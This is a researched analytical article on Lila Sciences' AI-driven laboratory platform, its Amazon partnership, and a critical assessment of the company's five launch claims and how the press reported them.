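Opening the platform to partners took longer than the launch release might suggest. Hu (2025) reported for Reuters, in *AI lab Lila Sciences tops $1.3 billion valuation with new Nvidia backing*, that the October funding was still partly meant to open the platform to customers. By mid-2026, according to Sacra, Lila was selling two services. With Catalyst, a customer's own researchers use Lila's AI and laboratories. With Creation, Lila runs the whole search and delivers a tested molecule or material, sometimes with the basis for a new company.

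Amazon became the most prominent partner on 1 December 2026, when it announced Amazon Discovery Labs and committed up to $100 million. Its researchers will use Lila's AI and robotic laboratories to look for better data-centre coolants, lower-carbon fuels for aviation and heavy transport, and heat-sealable packaging coatings. They will also study the tiny material flaws that cause errors in quantum computers. Newsroom America's *Amazon Launches Discovery Labs With $100 Million Push to Find New Materials* (2026) reported that Amazon will count a material as a discovery only when it works in the real world. A coolant, for example, must stay stable at the scale of a full data centre. The standard is demanding because many materials that do well in a laboratory are too expensive, too fragile or too hard to make in quantity.

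Adding the $100 million to Lila's funding would be misleading, because it is the most Amazon will spend on a research programme, and Amazon did not say how much of it Lila would receive. Some of the money may also return to Amazon, whose cloud division, AWS, is Lila's main cloud provider.

The deal gives one answer to the question of ownership, which the launch release left open. Faisal, again citing Reuters, wrote that Amazon "will own the discoveries" through a perpetual licence. A licence normally gives the right to use something somebody else owns, so the wording is confusing, but Amazon will at least be able to use the results indefinitely. AWS plans to let other companies use the system from the second half of 2027, starting with drug, chemical, energy and materials companies.

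### The launch team in 2026

Several of the launch executives were still at Lila in 2026. Von Maltzahn spoke for the company as chief executive when Amazon announced its programme. In July, Beam and Gómez-Bombarelli were describing Lila's work, and Stanley was leading a team there.

Dina (2026) reported in *Astromech raised $20mn at a $3.8bn valuation* that Church and the entrepreneur Ben Lamm raised $20 million in August 2026 for another company, Astromech, which uses AI trained on evolutionary history to predict where biology will fail. Church has long been involved with many companies at once, so this does not mean he had left Lila.

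## What Lila said it had achieved, and how the press reported it

In the launch release, Flagship Pioneering listed five results from Lila's first years, with one line for each. It said they exceeded "human and existing AI-powered benchmarks", but it named no benchmark and supplied no data. SiliconANGLE reported that Lila acknowledged its results were not yet public because it had been operating in stealth. Nobody outside the company could therefore evaluate them. Nangia found that Lila had still released no data on the four laboratory results by December 2025. The most detailed public evidence dates from August and September 2026 and mainly concerns two of the five results.

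*Join Our Mission*, von Maltzahn's (2025) launch post on Lila's website, has nearly the same list, but he credited "Lila's team and Autonomous Science platform", whereas Flagship credited the platform. His version is probably more accurate, because scientists were still running experiments with the AI as a partner at the time.

### Reasoning models

The first result was a set of large language models with "state-of-the-art reasoning capabilities" on scientific problems and benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which developers use to compare models. "State of the art" means the best score so far, so the claim needs a named benchmark, a list of rival models and a date. Flagship gave none of these. AI companies were releasing stronger models every few months, so a model that led in early 2025 could easily have fallen behind by the summer. The scores would also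 be less meaningful if Lila's models had seen the questions during training, since they might have memorised the answers.

Even a record score would be weak evidence that a model can do research, because people already know the answers to exam questions. In a later Lila study, *AI-guided high-throughput discovery of iridium- and ruthenium-free palladium-oxide catalysts*, Jenewein, Habib Zadeh and colleagues (2026) included a test closer to real research, choosing the next experiment. Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, did worse than random selection when it chose by itself. Lila's full system did much better, but it combined a language model with statistical models trained on Lila's measurements, so the test does not show how good Lila's own language models were.

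### Genetic medicines

Flagship also claimed that Lila had generated "optimal genetic medicine constructs" that outperformed products on the market. A construct is a piece of DNA or RNA designed to make cells do something useful, often to produce a particular protein. Flagship did not name the products or say what it had measured. "Optimal" is hard to justify, because nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. Lila Sciences' *From prompt to CAR-T* (2026) similarly criticizes conventional drug development because the final drug may be only the best of a few candidates.

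Von Maltzahn gave more detail on 17 April 2025 in a podcast interview, ARK Invest's *How Lila Is Redefining Scientific Discovery With Geoffrey von Maltzahn* (2025). ARK's venture fund was one of Lila's seed investors. According to Nangia's summary, he described a project on messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries the instructions for a protein to the parts of the cell that build it. By his account, three people with no expertise in mRNA biology spent four months on the project and found sequences that yielded more than three times as much protein as those in the Moderna or BioNTech Covid-19 vaccines.

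Such a gain is possible because many different mRNA sequences encode the same protein. Most amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, can be encoded in several ways. The stretches at either end of the mRNA don't code for protein, but they affect how readily the cell makes protein from it and how soon the cell breaks it down. A designer can therefore change the mRNA so that cells make more of the same protein.

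To check the threefold figure, a reader would need to know which protein the team compared, in what cells, how long after delivery they measured it and how many times they repeated the test. The reader would also need to know whether both sequences entered the cells in the same kind of particle, since a better particle can raise output by itself. If the figure holds up, it might allow a smaller dose, but it would not mean a vaccine three times as good, because a vaccine has to provoke a strong immune response safely, survive storage and be practical to manufacture. Vaccines are also an odd comparison for a claim about "therapeutics", unless Lila had tested other products too.

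According to the much more detailed August 2026 account, Lila had by then designed, made and tested more than 950,000 mRNA sequences, about 17 times as many as a year earlier. That implies a total of roughly 56,000 in the summer of 2025, so most of this work came after the launch.

Some of the sequences encoded erythropoietin, a protein that stimulates the production of red blood cells. On day 15 they produced as much of it as benchmark sequences did on day 2. For five other proteins, Lila's mRNA lasted substantially longer in human cells than the benchmarks. These results make it more believable that Lila can improve on existing designs, but they mostly concern how long mRNA keeps working and do not document the threefold gain. Lila also said it could compare its sequences only with published ones, because drug companies keep their formulations secret.

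Lila then tried its mRNA in CAR-T therapy, a treatment that makes a patient's immune cells, called T cells, attack other cells such as cancerous B cells. Normally a laboratory engineers the T cells outside the body, which is slow and expensive. Lila instead delivered mRNA in fatty particles to engineer them inside the body. Three scientists, none with a background in CAR-T, began in July 2025 and had data from monkeys within six months. The project started after the launch, so it can't be among the results that Flagship announced.

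Lila Sciences called the monkey results "unambiguous", but it gave inconsistent accounts of them. According to the main text, the treatment drove B cells to near zero by day 4 and kept them there through day 14. The accompanying chart shows them near zero through day 7 but back at 45% of their starting level on day 14, compared with 146% for a competitor's treatment. Lila's treatment did much better than the competitor's either way, but without the number of animals it is hard to know how reliable the result is.

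Human trials would still have to establish whether the treatment is safe and effective, but preclinical results can be worth a lot of money. Latent Space pointed out that AbbVie paid $2.1 billion for Capstan based on preclinical data for the same kind of therapy.

### Antibodies and other binders

Flagship wrote that Lila had discovered and validated "hundreds" of new antibodies, peptides and binders for a broad range of targets. Many drugs work by attaching to a molecule involved in a disease, and a binder is anything that attaches to a chosen target. Antibodies do this naturally in the immune system. Peptides are short chains of the building blocks of proteins.

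This is the only claim on the list with even a rough number, but the number means little without a success rate. If Lila had 300 working binders, it would have needed to test about 1,500 designs at a success rate of 20%, or 150,000 at 0.2%. In the second case, the result would be stronger evidence of the laboratory's capacity than of the AI's judgement. Nangia gives 20% as the rate for Chai 2, an antibody-design model from the start-up Chai Discovery, and describes it as a hundredfold improvement on earlier computational methods.

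"Validated" might mean only that each molecule bound to its target in a test tube. A drug must also bind tightly and selectively, avoid causing a harmful immune reaction and improve the patient's condition. Flagship named no targets and gave no measurements of binding strength. No paper or dataset on these binders has turned up since, although a CNBC profile that Lila Sciences (2026) reposted in May 2026 still cited new antibodies as early proof of concept.

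### Hydrogen catalysts without platinum-group metals

Producers of green hydrogen use renewable electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The machine that does this, an electrolyser, has two electrodes, and each needs a catalyst to speed up its reaction. One common type is strongly acidic inside, and its catalysts are usually platinum on the hydrogen side and iridium on the oxygen side. Both are platinum-group metals, six scarce elements that also include palladium and ruthenium. Iridium is especially hard to replace because most cheaper materials soon dissolve in the acid.

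Flagship credited Lila with generating "unique non-platinum group metals". Metals are elements, so Flagship presumably meant new combinations of existing ones. It wrote that they cost a fraction of what commercial catalysts do, but did not give their composition or say which side of the electrolyser they were for.

Lila's executives gave more details over the following weeks, though their accounts don't quite match. John Gregoire told Latitude Media that the goal was an oxygen-side catalyst without iridium or similarly scarce materials, and the outlet reported that Lila found one without iridium within a couple of months of starting its laboratory. Von Maltzahn told Brodsky that the discovery took four months, with new compositions emerging about every two weeks. In the April interview, according to Nangia, he described two scientists who had found electrodes made of abundant metals that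 performed about as well as platinum at a thousandth of the cost.

The timings may differ because the first success came before the project ended. The comparison with platinum is harder to explain, since platinum is normally used on the hydrogen side. Either Lila found catalysts for both sides or someone simplified the story. It also matters whether the tests used acid, because alkaline electrolysers, another common type, already use nickel, so a cheap catalyst would be less remarkable there.

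Brodsky cited unnamed experts who estimated that conventional methods would have taken a decade. Nobody ran a conventional search for comparison, so the estimate can't be tested.

The thousandfold saving probably refers to the metal in the electrode, and it would not make hydrogen nearly that much cheaper. Jenewein and colleagues at Lila wrote that the cost of hydrogen often depends more on an electrolyser's efficiency and lifetime than on how much precious metal it contains. They want to replace iridium mainly because it is a by-product of mining for other metals, so producers can't easily make more of it when demand rises.

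A September 2026 paper is the best public evidence of what Lila's platform can do, but it complicates the launch claim. The team tested 2,942 metal oxides as oxygen-side catalysts. Software proposed the compositions, and machines deposited them as thin films and ran current through them in sulphuric acid. The results guided the next choices. Machines did more than 90% of the laboratory work, while people moved samples between stations and reviewed candidates. At Lila's average rate of about 240 catalysts a week, the screening would have taken around 12 weeks.

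The catalysts without platinum-group metals did not last, and the best, mostly cobalt with a little zirconium, failed within four hours. The most successful catalyst was palladium oxide with traces of indium and manganese. It initially needed an overpotential (the voltage beyond the theoretical minimum) of 0.45 volts, close to the 0.41 volts of a ruthenium catalyst. It then ran for more than 1,000 hours and kept 96% of its palladium, while the ruthenium catalyst had lost about 40% of its metal after 661 hours.

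Palladium, a platinum-group metal, makes up about 99.9% of the metal atoms in the winning catalyst, so it is not the kind of catalyst that Flagship described in 2025. The discovery could still be useful, because palladium's annual supply is more than ten times that of iridium.

The earlier catalyst may have been for the hydrogen side or for alkaline electrolysers, or Lila may be keeping it secret while it seeks patents. It may also have worked well at first and then worn out, as the cobalt ones did. But if Lila already had a cheap and durable catalyst for the acidic oxygen side in early 2025, it is hard to see why its researchers were presenting palladium as a "near-term option" eighteen months later. Lila was still pursuing the original goal in July 2026. Latent Space reported that an experienced researcher had called some of the AI's suggestions for catalysts without platinum-group metals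 stupid, but that these became the best performers Lila had made.

The paper also compared Lila's system with simpler ways of choosing experiments, using a model trained on the finished data. Lila's system had to try 11 groups of materials to be 90% sure of finding a palladium catalyst, compared with 18 for random choice. A simpler algorithm that always searches for rare high performers needed 10, so Lila's system had no advantage over it in finding palladium. Lila's system did better than every simpler method at finding good trade-offs between performance and durability.

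Even the palladium catalyst is some way from a product. The researchers tested it at room temperature and 10 milliamps per square centimetre. Commercial acidic electrolysers run hotter, typically at a hundred or more times that current density, and must last many thousands of hours. Gregoire told Latitude Media that what the AI learned from the search for an iridium substitute might be worth more than the catalyst itself.

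Jenewein and colleagues released the code and data behind their main figures, so outsiders can examine a Lila result in detail. The hosting account is called "fl97inc", which is further evidence that Lila was Flagship Labs 97. Toyota's research institute (TRI) and Northwestern University made a claim much like Lila's original one, that a catalyst could match iridium at a fraction of the cost. They published theirs in a chemistry journal.

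### Carbon-capture materials

Many carbon-capture systems pass gas over a sorbent, a material that holds carbon dioxide, and later heat the sorbent to release the carbon dioxide for storage. Flagship claimed an advance over "leading products" in capacity (how much carbon dioxide the sorbent can hold), thermal stability (how well it withstands heat) and "kinetic binding". The last term presumably means how quickly the sorbent takes up the gas, though it is not a standard measure.

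The release and the post differ most on carbon capture. Flagship described the "design of new material for industrial-scale carbon capture", while von Maltzahn described the "discovery of a portfolio of world-class sorbent materials". A chemist can design a material on a computer without making it, but "discovery" suggests that Lila had made and tested something. The claim is also easier to meet with a portfolio, because one material could have the highest capacity and another the best stability, whereas a plant needs a single material that combines these strengths. Von Maltzahn left out "industrial-scale", perhaps the most demanding part of Flagship's version, since a sorbent that is easy to make by the gram may be impractical to make by the tonne.

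A useful comparison would specify the commercial products, the temperature, the humidity, how many times the researchers reused each sorbent, and the concentration of carbon dioxide. The concentration matters because industrial exhaust can contain 10% or more carbon dioxide, while ordinary air contains about 0.04%, and a good sorbent for one may be poor for the other.

By July 2026, Lila was working on metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals that can trap carbon dioxide. Latent Space reported that the AI's knowledge of small-molecule chemistry had helped with this work, and Lila had also developed its much faster way of testing the crystals. Both are reasons to think Lila can search for sorbents efficiently, but neither provides the missing comparison with commercial products.

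### The first press coverage

Trade and technology outlets took most of their early information from Flagship's release, though several added interviews or background. *Lila Sciences Raises $200M to Automate Scientific Discovery with AI and Robotics* (Kasianov, 2025) appeared in BiopharmaTrend the day after the launch. None of the five articles compared here mentioned all five results.

| Article | Reasoning models | Genetic medicines | Binders | Hydrogen catalysts | Carbon capture |
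|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiliconANGLE | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| BioPharma Dive | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| pharmaphorum | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kasianov, BiopharmaTrend | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brodsky, IBM Think | No | No | No | Yes | No |

SiliconANGLE was the most direct about the lack of evidence, reporting that no independent academics had reviewed the research. It added that Lila intended to be more open now that it had left stealth.

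Elsewhere in the article, though, SiliconANGLE went further than the release. It wrote that Lila had used its language models to generate the genetic medicines, which Flagship had not said. It said the carbon-capture materials took carbon from the atmosphere, but Flagship had mentioned only industrial-scale capture, which could equally mean capture from factory exhaust. It also reported that every project had produced physical results within a few months. The release gives no project timings, so that detail may have come from The New York Times, whose interviews SiliconANGLE quoted.

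BioPharma Dive interviewed Molly Gibson and presented the results as Lila's claims. Gibson said the models had so far helped with early discovery, and she hoped that better early research would eventually raise the success rate of clinical trials. The article also cited people in biotechnology who expect AI to be one useful tool among many. PitchBook, a financial data company also cited in the article, had found that drug companies were increasingly outsourcing AI development. That trend could help Lila, which planned to work with outside companies.

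BioPharma Dive later corrected its account of two executives' careers to say that Andrew Beam had come from Flagship and Kenneth Stanley from OpenAI. The correction did not concern the scientific results.

pharmaphorum stayed closest to the release. It called the results "achievements claimed by the startup" but did not ask for evidence or quote a sceptic. Leaving out both materials projects made sense for its pharmaceutical readers, but it also made Lila look more like an ordinary drug-discovery company. Kasianov was more cautious, noting that Lila had not disclosed specific details. He did credit von Maltzahn with Afeyan's hypothesis about scale.

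Brodsky obtained the most new information about a single project, by interviewing von Maltzahn, and was also the least sceptical about it. He described Lila's results as "already proving impressive" based on the chief executive's account of the catalysts. Payel Das and Thomas Wolf provided some outside perspective in the article, but neither assessed Lila's data. Brodsky's own doubts were about the business model, which he called unproven.

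Some later summaries repeated Lila's claims without attribution. On 18 March, AIChE's *Lila Sciences' automated labs drive innovation in science* (2025), an item in a newsletter for chemical engineers, reported that Lila's laboratories had contributed to the discovery of "a cost-effective catalyst for green hydrogen production".
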